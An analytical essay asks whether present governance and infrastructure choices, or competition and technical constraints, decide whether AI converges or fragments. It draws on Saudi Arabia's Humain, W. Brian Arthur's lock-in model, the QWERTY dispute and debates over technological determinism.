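# Do governance and infrastructure choices decide whether AI converges or fragments?

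## What would count as a converged or a fragmented AI landscape

Artificial intelligence depends on chips, data centres, models and laws, which many different companies and governments make and control. Convergence is movement toward one connected landscape, in which a bank in Seoul and a hospital in Nairobi use much the same hardware and models under much the same rules, or at least ones that work together. Fragmentation is movement toward several landscapes that work poorly together.

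Fragmentation is expensive because a company that sells an AI product in ten countries has to pay to comply with each difference between their rules, and countries that build separate chip industries pay for the same kind of factory twice. Sharing systems carries risks too, because a fault in a model that everyone uses affects everyone, and whoever controls a shared part can withhold it. People who agree on these effects still disagree about what will decide whether AI converges or fragments. Some think the decisions governments and companies are making now will settle it. Others think competition, engineering or the rivalry between the United States and China will settle it more or less regardless of those decisions.

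### The AI stack

Engineers speak of an AI "stack" because most layers rest on the ones beneath them. Six layers matter here.

- Chips do the calculations. If this layer is shared, developers everywhere can buy the same processors and program them with the same software; if it splits, some countries cannot buy them and build on others.
- Data centres house the chips and supply them with power. Sharing means that companies rent computing across borders, and splitting means that each country or bloc keeps its AI on machines at home.
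- Models are the trained systems, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers share this layer when they build on the same models, and it splits when owners or laws close one side's models to the other.
- Protocols are agreed formats in which programs exchange requests and data. With shared ones, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) can use another company's tools; with split ones it works only inside its maker's products.
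- Applications are what people actually use. Either the same assistant is on sale in Riyadh and Paris, or each market has its own.
- Rules include laws, technical standards and export licences. They are shared to the extent that a company which satisfies one regulator has done most of the work of satisfying the next, and split to the extent that it must start again.

A country can import its chips, download its models from somewhere else and write its own laws. We can therefore say whether AI is converging only for a specific layer, such as chips, models or laws.

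### Alike, connected, or under one hand

Anyone who claims that AI is converging also has to say in which sense. The word can mean that systems, markets or rules are becoming more alike, becoming better able to work together, or coming under common control. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study for a Montreal research centre, defines technical interoperability as a connection between the infrastructures of different systems. It defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, as when several countries write the same standard into their laws. The study then treats similarity, overlap, harmonisation and interoperability as effectively one concept, that of simplifying the governance landscape. That is reasonable for a firm working out which rules to follow, but it is too coarse for the present question, because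 two systems can be very alike and have no connection to each other.

For example, Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, trained an Arabic language model called Allam on about 4,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says in *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026) that training Allam taught his team how the transformer works. OpenAI's models use the same neural-network design, so they are built like Allam, but they have a different owner and neither needs the other to run.

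The telephone system is the reverse case. A call from Riyadh to Shanghai crosses networks with different equipment, owners and laws, but it goes through because the operators have agreed on how to hand calls over.

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, gives an example of common control on its own. The department authorised Humain and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that both meet security and reporting requirements. The two countries are regional rivals with similar ambitions in AI (Fortune, 2025). A licence to buy chips does not connect the two companies' data centres or make their models similar, but it gives one US agency some control over both companies. The example is imperfect because the chips themselves are alike, but the control comes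 from the licence and would exist even if the companies had asked for different chips.

### Network effects and the number of suppliers

Telephones also illustrate network effects. A network is more valuable to each user when it reaches more people, so operators have a strong reason to connect their networks. According to a commentary in Caixin Global, this is why national controls have split telephone systems and the internet at the surface but never at the base.

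Network effects can lead separate networks to connect, which leaves control dispersed, or lead everyone to move to one company's network, which concentrates it. Users get the wider reach either way. The strength of network effects also varies by layer. A model that a hospital runs on its own machines answers just as well if nobody else uses it, and the hospital benefits from the model's popularity only indirectly, through more tools and more programmers who know it.

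The number of suppliers does not show whether the AI landscape has converged. Humain buys chips from Nvidia and from its American competitor AMD. Wccftech reported that AMD agreed to supply its own software ecosystem, ROCm, along with the chips. Nvidia's chips use different software, CUDA, and programs written for one often need rework before they run well on the other. A buyer with only two suppliers can therefore end up with two systems side by side. In the extreme, one company might supply every chip in America's partner countries and another every chip in China and its partners. That market would be completely divided, even with only two sellers. By contrast, many firms make USB cables, and nearly all of the cables are interchangeable.

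### Humain: American chips and a Chinese model

Humain is a good company on which to try these distinctions, because it has a stake in every layer.

Humain's hardware is largely American. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among Humain's partners, in addition to Nvidia and AMD. According to the Saudi Gazette, Humain plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, far more than the US government approved in November 2025. Humain is also expanding into the United States, but it needs further permission to install more than the approved number in Saudi Arabia.

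In September 2026 Humain launched an AI cloud on Nvidia machines in Saudi Arabia. *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) reports a capacity of 1.1 megawatts, more than 90% of it in use, with 35.1 megawatts planned by 2027. That is a tiny fraction of Humain's declared target of 3 gigawatts of data centres. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce already uses the cloud for inspections and fraud detection. Humain also builds for customers abroad. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts are for an unnamed customer in the United States.

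In the same week as the cloud launch, HUMAIN (2026) unveiled humain-m3, an Arabic language model developed by MiniMax, a Chinese company based in Shanghai. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* reports that Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it. MiniMax started from its own M3, an open-weight model, which means its trained parameters are published for others to download and run. The Arabic version has 428 billion parameters and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic text.

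By Humain's own figures, humain-m3 averages 89.37% on seven Arabic tests. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* that this is about nine points above the original M3 and about two above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. So the Arabic training improved M3 considerably, but humain-m3 leads the American models only slightly.

Humain's model, humain-m3, derives from the Chinese model M3, and developers can try it on Humain's platform, Humain Node. Some press reports confuse the two and say that Humain is building a whole platform on a Chinese model. Amin wants Humain to be a marketplace for open models in general, a "Switzerland" between the two powers, and has made agreements with Reflection AI in the United States and Mistral in France. Ismail doesn't say that humain-m3 runs on the Nvidia cloud, so "a Chinese model on American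 chips" fairly describes the company, but perhaps not any particular machine.

In August 2025 Humain began hosting OpenAI's open-weight models in Saudi Arabia, on hardware from the American company Groq. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts first regional deployment of OpenAI models through HUMAIN-Groq partnership*, Amin called the service fully aligned with Saudi regulations and data laws. The country has also been joining shared rule-making. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* (2026) reports on its first meeting as a member of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts committed to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

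If convergence means becoming alike, Humain is converging with almost everyone else in AI. It uses the same chips as American companies and a model closely related to one that anyone can download from MiniMax. Only its Arabic training and its applications, such as the chatbot Humain Chat, are distinctly its own. It is also fairly well connected, since developers can use models from several countries through its interfaces.

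The split is in who has control, and it is uneven. The US government can refuse the next shipment of chips, and the Saudi government makes the law on data. MiniMax cannot take back weights that Humain already holds, although the skill to make a successor is probably more concentrated in Shanghai than in Riyadh, since MiniMax developed the base model. In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the analyst Chen Jing describes the deal as a shift towards exporting technical standards. That claim goes further than the facts support, because Humain took one Chinese base model while keeping its American and French partners, and using a model's weights does not require adopting Chinese rules.

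Humain's route is becoming common. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to 华尔街见闻. The number that train an open-weight model further on local material had more than doubled since the end of 2024.

### Governance, infrastructure and integration choices

This arrangement involved several kinds of decision. A governance choice is a decision by a government, an international body or a company about the rules for building, sharing or using AI. In June 2026, for example, the US government issued an export-control directive that led to the suspension of access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 a few days after its release. Worldwide access returned in July. An infrastructure choice is about who builds, supplies, owns or may use chips, data centres, energy and networks, such as Humain's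 decision to put its Nvidia cloud inside the kingdom. An integration choice is about which systems connect and through which protocols. Amin's marketplace, for example, gives customers one place to reach models by different makers.

The categories overlap slightly. For example, the Commerce Department's licence belongs under both of the first two headings because it was a rule about infrastructure.

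### What it means for a choice to decide

To say that a choice decided an outcome is to claim that the outcome would otherwise have been different. This suggests testing the claim by asking what would have happened if an actor had taken another option that was really open to it.

Anyone who claims that choices decide the future of AI has to say which outcome they mean, at which layer and by when. Humain's Arabic model, Allam, shows why. Humain could not realistically have trained a frontier model from scratch. Amin says that this takes expert researchers and a great deal of computing power, and he contrasts the 4,000 processors behind Allam with the hundreds of thousands at OpenAI. Humain probably could have started from an American open-weight model, since it was already hosting OpenAI's. That would perhaps have made little difference to whether Saudi Arabia has a capable Arabic model that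 it can run for itself, but it would have added one country to those that build on American models.

They also have to say how much difference the choice makes. Let F be an outcome, such as the world having two chip systems by 2035 that cannot run each other's software. Suppose an actor can take either option a or option b. Let P(F | a) be the probability of F if the actor takes a, and P(F | b) the probability if it takes b.

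- On the strong reading, choices fix the outcome: one of these probabilities is close to 1 and the other close to 0.
- On the moderate reading, choices shift the odds, say from 70% to 40%.
- On the weak reading, the two probabilities are about equal, and the choice changes only the timing of F or its details.

The moderate reading is broad, since a shift of two percentage points and a shift of fifty both qualify. The answer also depends on who counts as the actor. No single buyer of chips could change the world's supply, but all the buyers together might, and so might the US government alone. If every government in a given position would yield to the same pressure, it is doubtful that any of them ever had another option. Much of the disagreement about AI's direction is about whether governments have such options.

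There are four main positions:

- Present choices about development, governance and infrastructure decide whether AI converges or fragments.
- Competition and technical constraints decide it, and deliberate choice matters much less, a view known as technological determinism.
- The rivalry between the United States and China decides it, by pressing other countries to pick between the US-led supply-chain coalition Pax Silica and the China-initiated World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a prospect that Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes.
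- Each part of the technology has its own answer, so that, as the commentary in Caixin Global has it, hardware divides while models spread.

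## The case that present choices decide the outcome

The claim that present choices decide whether AI converges or fragments rests on a short argument:

1. Several futures are feasible, and some are more connected than others.
2. Early choices feed on themselves, because each person who adopts a technology or a rule gives the next one more reason to adopt it.
3. Reversing a choice therefore costs more the longer people wait.
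4. So the choices that governments and companies make now, while changing course is still cheap, decide which future arrives.

Writers on AI tend to assert one or two of these steps and take the rest for granted. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI's trajectory "is not fixed" and that the choices developers, governments, institutions and communities make over the coming years will shape it. They mainly mean AI's capabilities and dangers, so their claim gives only general support to the idea that several futures are possible. Saying that choices will shape the trajectory is also a weaker claim than saying they will decide it, and they write that AI's effects also depend on technical breakthroughs and economic conditions, which nobody chooses.

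*The closing window for AI governance*, a mid-2025 commentary from the Centre for Future Generations on ten scenarios of AI's future, says that today's decisions will significantly shape which futures become possible or probable, and that the time to influence them is running out fast.

The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* describes futures that directly concern convergence. In one, the European Union formally stays in Pax Silica but continues with its own AI rules and infrastructure. In another, Pax Silica and WAICO grow into competing camps, although some countries might join both. In a third, a group of countries builds a regional alternative. Much depends on which coalition the rest of the world chooses to join.

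Describing three futures is much easier than showing that all three could happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The image fits a single actor with time to think, but it is less clear that it fits a company whose competitors have already adopted the invention.

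### Decisions behind today's dominant AI products

One way to test whether present choices decide the outcome is to look for past decisions that people could have made differently. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) start from today's leading AI products and work backwards. They record which decision or resource made each later step possible, then pick out the decisions with the largest effects.

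Many of these were management decisions. Around the time of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI began selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside developers send requests to a model without having a copy of it. The leading labs also formed alliances with the big cloud companies. Fletcher and Khan conclude that distribution, connections to other software and price mattered more to adoption than benchmark scores did. They write that developments that look inevitable in retrospect were "consciously selected pathways".

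They also list options the industry did not take, such as open research collaboration after GPT-3, protecting long-term safety research from commercial demands, and outside enforcement of safety commitments. In their account, the industry passed these up because labs needed investment, faced competitors and had to turn capability into revenue. With that explanation they concede a good deal to technological determinism, since any lab in OpenAI's position might have yielded to the same pressure.

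Fletcher and Khan's work is good evidence that people made consequential decisions, but weaker evidence that different people would have decided differently. They set out to avoid assuming that the present was inevitable, and they trace only the paths that led to the winners, so they find a decision at every fork. Their method can't show how likely the alternatives were.

Fletcher and Khan are more persuasive on how an early lead sustains itself. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left OpenAI and helped found a rival, Thinking Machines Lab, but all three returned in January 2026. Fletcher and Khan offer several possible reasons, including that OpenAI still had the best computing resources and distribution for their research. If that is right, OpenAI's size helped it win back people a challenger needed.

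### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In his 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur gave a precise account of how early choices of a technology can make later users more likely to choose it too. An example with small numbers shows how this works.

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever benefits them more when they arrive, and never switch. Half are R-types, who lean towards A, and half are S-types, who lean towards B. Everyone also gains one unit for each person who already uses the same technology. The numbers of users so far are n(A) and n(B).

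- An R-type gets 10 + n(A) from A and 8 + n(B) from B.
- An S-type gets 8 + n(A) from A and 10 + n(B) from B.

At first, people follow their tastes. R-types pick A and S-types pick B, so A's lead, n(A) − n(B), rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. Suppose that by chance A reaches 5 users and B reaches 2. The next S-type would get 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 2 = 12 from B, so they pick A despite their taste for B. R-types already prefer A, so from here on everyone picks A and each new user lengthens its lead.

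The tipping point is a lead of more than 2, because an S-type prefers B by 2. At exactly 2, an S-type is indifferent, and we assume they follow their taste. One technology eventually gets 3 ahead by chance, on average after only nine people have chosen.

Economists call this path dependence, meaning that where the market ends up depends on small early events, here the order in which people happened to arrive. The market reaches lock-in, where leaving the established technology costs more than almost anyone will pay. In the model, someone who wants to win an S-type back to B must pay them more than A's lead minus 2. For an R-type, who preferred A from the start, the payment must be more than the lead plus 2.

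| A's lead | Chance that A takes the whole market | Payment that brings an S-type to B | Payment that brings an R-type to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | none | more than 2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | none | more than 3 |
| 2 | 5/6 | none | more than 4 |
| 3 | certain, unless someone pays | more than 1 | more than 5 |
| 10 | certain, unless someone pays | more than 8 | more than 12 |

Early intervention is very cheap in this model. If the first person to arrive is an S-type and is left alone, they pick B, and A's chance of taking the market drops to one in three. A government could get them to pick A for a little over 2 units, which would make A's chance two in three.

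Suppose the government waits until A leads by 10 before helping B. Paying the next eight people to choose B costs about 36 units if they are all S-types (8 + 7 + … + 1) and about 68 if they are all R-types. This only cuts A's lead to 2, and A still wins five times in six from there.

Given its assumptions, the model supports the steps about self-reinforcement and rising cost, but it supports the conclusion more weakly. One early choice moves the odds from one in three to two in three, even though the model gives small events as much power as a theorist reasonably could. That is a large effect, but it supports only the moderate reading of "decide". Arthur's early adopters also determine the outcome by accident, since each is choosing only for themselves, whereas the argument about AI requires someone who sees what is at stake and acts on purpose.

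### The dispute over harmful lock-in

In the example neither technology is better, so it hardly matters to people as a whole which one wins. It would matter if B improved faster, with each of its users adding 2 units instead of 1. If the first three arrivals happened to be R-types, A would still get 3 users, the next S-type would choose A because it offers 11 units and B offers 10, and A would take the market. After 100 people had joined A, a new R-type would get 110 units from it. If those 100 people had chosen B, the same R-type would get 208 from B.

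Paul David thought this had happened to the typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), he argued that typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout soon repaid the cost of retraining.

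In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence. They found the Navy tests badly designed and noted signs that Dvorak himself was involved in them. A more careful government study in 1956 had found no case for retraining typists.

They also had a theoretical objection, which the numbers above illustrate. If B is worth nearly 100 units more to each later user, anyone who owns B has an incentive to pay the first few people to take it. Just over 2 units in total would be enough, because once two R-types are using B, a third gets 12 from it and 10 from A, and so chooses B without being paid. On this view, a market usually escapes a bad standard because somebody can profit from the change.

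Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished three kinds of path dependence. In the first, history matters but nobody loses by it, as with the side of the road on which a country drives. In the second, people regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. In the third, the worrying kind, people could have recognized and arranged a better outcome but did not. They argued that convincing examples of the third kind are very rare.

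David replied that path dependence is a claim about how a process unfolds, which can be true whether or not the result is inefficient. Arthur's model deals with technologies that nobody owns, such as a keyboard layout or an open protocol. Nobody collects the later profits from these technologies, so nobody has much reason to pay the early users. Arthur also pointed to nuclear power. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines in the 1950s, the American power industry then built on that experience, and some engineers thought gas-cooled reactors might have turned out better.

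Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards. But much of that dispute is irrelevant to AI, because an early decision could determine whether the world has one chip system or two even if neither arrangement is a mistake.

Their objection does weaken the claim about rising costs. Whether leaving an established technology is too expensive depends on what people gain by leaving. At a lead of 10, an R-type will switch to B for any gain over 12 units, so if somebody improves B by 15, they will switch without any other incentive. Governments may also accept costs that no ordinary user would, for instance because they don't want to depend on a rival's chips. A high cost of reversal therefore doesn't make a result permanent, and anyone who predicts lock-in for AI should say what the gains from leaving will be as well as the costs.

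### How well AI fits the model

Adopters in Arthur's model choose once, whereas people who use AI models choose repeatedly. A developer who reaches an AI model through an API can often switch to a competitor by changing a few lines of code and repeating some tests, and Humain lets its customers pick among models from several countries. At first sight, this difference makes Arthur's model seem useless for AI.

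The tipping point depends on how much each additional user is worth to the others. This amount, r, was 1 in the first example. The tipping point is a lead of more than 2/r users, so if r is 0.01, A must get more than 200 users ahead before S-types give up on B. If r is zero, there is no tipping point, and each type uses what it likes. For a language model that a hospital runs on its own machines, r is close to zero. It is higher for chips, because a programmer who knows Nvidia's CUDA software is useful to everyone with Nvidia chips.

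The ease of switching models can also mislead. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) proposes that a technology has become infrastructure when other people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. A model on its own mostly fails this test, but an assistant that holds a company's documents and permissions, and that staff have organised their day around, may well pass. This fits Fletcher and Khan's finding that distribution and integration drove adoption. Herrera acknowledges that these proposals are conceptual and that nobody has yet validated them empirically.

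However, some business ties in the industry have weakened quickly. Scale AI, an American company, used to supply training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time, which looks like an entrenched position. In 2025 Meta bought into Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Fletcher and Khan describe how the three labs then began to cut ties with the company, which had become a competitor's supplier. Switching must have had drawbacks for the labs, but they evidently considered staying worse.

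A more basic problem with using Arthur's model to predict fragmentation is that, in the model, a single population converges on one technology. A split requires the benefits of having fellow users to stop at a border. Suppose Chinese users gain only from other Chinese users, and Americans only from other Americans. Each country then settles on a technology independently, and if A and B have even odds in each, the two countries end up with different technologies half of the time.

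Suppose instead that engineers make A and B fully interoperable, so that each user benefits from the users of both. An R-type then gets 10 + n(A) + n(B) from A and 8 + n(A) + n(B) from B. Because the user counts cancel out, each person chooses by taste alone, and there is no lock-in however long the process runs.

Perhaps the best argument that present choices decide the outcome is that the same pull towards large networks can unite the world on one system, divide it into blocs or leave people free to mix, depending on who is allowed and able to connect to whom. Governments control a good part of this access through data laws and export licences, and companies control much of the rest. Decisions about connection may therefore matter more than decisions about which technology to back.

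### The AI triad study and its deadline

*The AI triad* (Lin, Hua and Ying, 2026) argues that the United States, China and the European Union are already building separate AI ecosystems, and that the differences are becoming part of their architectures, data rules, talent flows and regulations. Lin, Hua and Ying are researchers at South China Normal University in Guangzhou, and their seven-page article appeared in the first issue of a new journal, *Artificial Intelligence & Environment*.

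ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* reports that a research team compared policy documents from the three capitals with benchmark scores for 13 AI models, data on chip supply chains, patent filings and the publication records of nearly 500,000 research papers. The team used this evidence to describe three paths.

- The American path relies on venture capital and a few very rich companies, which concentrate on large general-purpose models. The country attracts about 68% of the world's top AI researchers and leads in chip design.
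- The Chinese path is about putting AI to use widely, under state coordination, with a target of 70% adoption across manufacturing by 2027. China produces roughly 40% of AI research publications. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, works at 7 nanometres while TSMC in Taiwan works at 3, a lag of two or three years.
- The European path puts governance first, through the EU's AI Act. European models are smaller and built for efficiency, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips.

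The benchmark scores give the thesis little support. On the study's composite scale of 100, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 95, Anthropic's Claude 3 scores 94, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 scores 90 and the French Mistral Large 2 scores 89. The four models come from three supposedly diverging systems, yet they score within six points of one another, which looks more like convergence in ability. These scores measure how well a model answers questions, so they can't show whether it works with other developers' software. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

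The evidence on rules and platforms is more relevant. Lin and colleagues point to privacy and security laws that restrict the movement of data between countries, and to applications built around platforms with different APIs. A company that operates in all three places has to comply with three sets of rules and run parallel systems. But these obstacles differ greatly in size, since a data law can make sharing illegal, while a programmer can often connect two APIs with an adapter.

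The researchers' boldest claim, as ScienceBlog reports it, is that decisions in the next 24 to 36 months will probably determine the shape of AI development for decades. The study came out around the beginning of March 2026, so that period ends between about March 2028 and March 2029, and nine months of it have passed.

The basis for the number is unclear. Setting such a deadline requires knowing how fast the cost of changing course is rising and the most that anyone would pay to do it. In Arthur's model, if A's lead grew by one user a month and a government would pay an S-type up to 30 units to choose B, the chance to intervene would end when the lead reached 32, and we could calculate the date. ScienceBlog reports neither quantity for AI.

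It does report that chip factories take three to five years to build and that research cultures take decades to develop. A factory begun in March 2026 would therefore open between 2029 and 2031. Anyone who wants a factory by 2030 has good reason to start early, but these durations don't show that a decision in 2029 would come too late to matter.

Lin and colleagues also write more loosely of what decisions in "the next few years" may determine. Their figure of 24 to 36 months is probably best read as an informed guess by three researchers. The Centre for Future Generations was already warning of a rapidly closing window in mid-2025. Neither group says what would count as closed, so neither warning can turn out wrong.

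The study's own scenarios for the next five years are also hard to reconcile with a deadline. In one, divergence speeds up until the three systems are incompatible. In another, the powers compete but agree on limited standards in areas such as safety research. In the last, a major AI accident or a geopolitical crisis forces them into hurried coordination. If a crisis could still bring the systems together after years of drifting apart, the choices of 2026 to 2029 would not be final. Jedlička, writing about AI's future in general, expects public mobilisation and backlash to make its course branch and sometimes reverse. On that view, later choices also matter, which makes present ones somewhat less important.

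Lin and colleagues recommend acting before an accident happens, through minimum interoperability standards for high-stakes uses, more joint safety research and controlled channels for scientific exchange. None of these measures requires the three powers to adopt the same rules.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If early choices are as powerful as the argument requires, governments face a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing the technology has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

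Bengio and colleagues describe nearly the same problem for AI and call it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people unprotected.

The EU's AI Act shows how awkward it can be to time regulation. It took more than three years to pass, while the technology kept changing. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to act quickly, but its analysts worry that the Act came too soon. They fear that it will be difficult to amend and may commit European institutions to a course that doesn't match how AI develops. Rules can lock people in as chips can, because companies hire compliance staff and regulators set up offices around the text that passed.

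A choice can therefore decide an outcome without anyone steering towards it. A government might settle in 2026 whether its region ends up with a separate AI system without knowing it, much like the first S-type in Arthur's model. Early choices have large effects, which is a reason to make them carefully but does not show which ones to make.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later and to limit the consequences of error. Herrera goes further and calls for governance that anticipates dependencies before they become hard to change, which assumes some of the foresight that Collingridge thought was missing. Fletcher and Khan come closer to Collingridge when they ask governments and universities to keep the direction of AI open to challenge, partly by funding kinds of research that the leading companies neglect.

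Some choices about AI are much harder to reverse than others. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Chip controls are easier to adjust, since the US Commerce Department can refuse the next licence. A cautious government would therefore want better evidence before allowing an irreversible step than before taking one it can undo next year. However, a government that wants its own chips or rules to prevail gains if other countries find it hard to stop using them, so it may try to commit those countries before they know what they are giving up.

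## The case that competition and technical constraints decide it

Early choices can decide the future of AI only if the people making them could have chosen differently. Technological determinists think they mostly could not. Historians of technology usually use "determinist" as an accusation, but some people in the AI industry hold the view openly.

### Mechanize's argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the determinist case about as strongly as anyone could in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Their interest in being believed is a reason to check their evidence, but not to dismiss it.

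Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone now chooses, and that governments can delay a technology but can't prevent it. They argue that inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and that once the parts exist, somebody soon puts them together. Often several people do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day, 14 February 1876. In AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

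They also point to societies that had no contact with one another. The peoples of Mexico and Spain had been separated for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spaniards had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which different societies find independently.

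One objection is that people have sometimes turned a technology down. The United States, for example, almost gave up on nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues reply that this was easy because coal, gas and dams supply the same electricity at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain. They say cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, so nobody has yet been under much pressure to try it.

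The weapons example supports their argument less than it seems to. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Treaties and alliances have had a large effect on who has the bomb, even if perhaps nobody could have prevented it from existing.

If Barnett and colleagues are right, AI should become more similar everywhere, because developers who face the same problems will find the same solutions, and any country that holds back will fall behind.

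### Dafoe's account of competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe worked out a more careful version of the argument in 2015. He explained it again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He argues that an invention does more than open a door, because military and economic competition forces people through it.

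On Dafoe's account, people build what they like in the short run, for reasons of taste, religion or politics. But a way of living needs resources to last and spread, and it has to withstand competition from its neighbours. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others eventually have to copy it or lose ground. Historians can therefore see more useful tools spread over whole centuries more easily than in a single workshop or meeting, where they see people arguing and deciding.

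Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about two and a half centuries, put gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology. That is probably an overstatement, since some smiths kept making guns, but the country certainly fell far behind Europe. It could fall behind safely because it was an island country that nobody was trying to invade. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon and promised to come back with more. Within about fifteen years the regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn Western industry.

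How long a group can refuse a technology depends on how large an advantage it gives up. Suppose that adopters start with 1% of the world economy and grow by 3% a year, while everyone else grows by 1%. The ratio of adopters' output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.03/1.01 each year, so the adopters catch up after about 234 years. If they grow by 21% a year instead, they catch up after about 25 years.

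It is hard to get from determinism to a prediction of convergence. Barnett and colleagues compare countries that adopt AI with countries that don't, and the gap between them may well be enormous. But a country that builds a separate AI system still has AI. Its only disadvantages are those of not sharing a system, such as paying for duplicate chip factories or using a model that is some months behind. Disadvantages of that size might take many decades to do serious competitive harm, unless AI improves so fast that even a short lag is ruinous.

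Dafoe, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, describes how Britain kept many local electricity systems, which suited its preference for local control, until the extra cost became excessive and war added to the pressure. The country then adopted a national grid. Competition can thus push people to connect their systems, though in Britain this took a long time.

### Drago's replies

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the Mechanize essay point by point. The title compares that essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each work for one person.

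Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

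This is a good reply to the strong claim because it shows that a society can leave a useful idea unused for centuries. Dafoe can accept most of it, since he expects a technology to stay unused until a competitor benefits from it. Still, Mesoamerican cities often fought one another, and no city seems to have gained an advantage by building carts. Either carts were of little use in that terrain or nobody tried them, and competition can select only among technologies that somebody has tried.

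Drago's second reply concerns energy, which Barnett and colleagues consider easy to steer because it has many substitutes. He says wind and solar power were poor substitutes for coal at first. Governments subsidised them while they were too expensive, production grew, and costs fell until they could compete with fossil fuels. Drago puts renewables at close to half of electricity production, but that is nearer their share of global generating capacity. They produce about a third of the world's electricity.

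Even with the lower figure, this is probably his best argument. It refutes the strong claim, because a government can create the substitute that later makes an older technology easy to abandon. It also has some force against Dafoe, since the subsidies changed which technology was cheapest and therefore which one competition selected. But Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how much earlier investment in wind and solar would have achieved. He says that steering technology requires finding two workable paths and then foreseeing where each leads. Anyone who could reliably do even the first would have a very profitable business.

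Drago also argues that nothing could prove the Mechanize thesis false. If a society goes without some technology, Barnett and colleagues can always say that its advantage was not decisive or that too little time has passed, as they do with cloning. The criticism is fair, because they give neither a measure of advantage nor a time limit. Dafoe's version is easier to test, because he predicts that refusals last longer where rivals are weak or far away. Japan fits, but it is weak evidence because Dafoe went looking for such a case. He also doesn't say how long "eventually" is.

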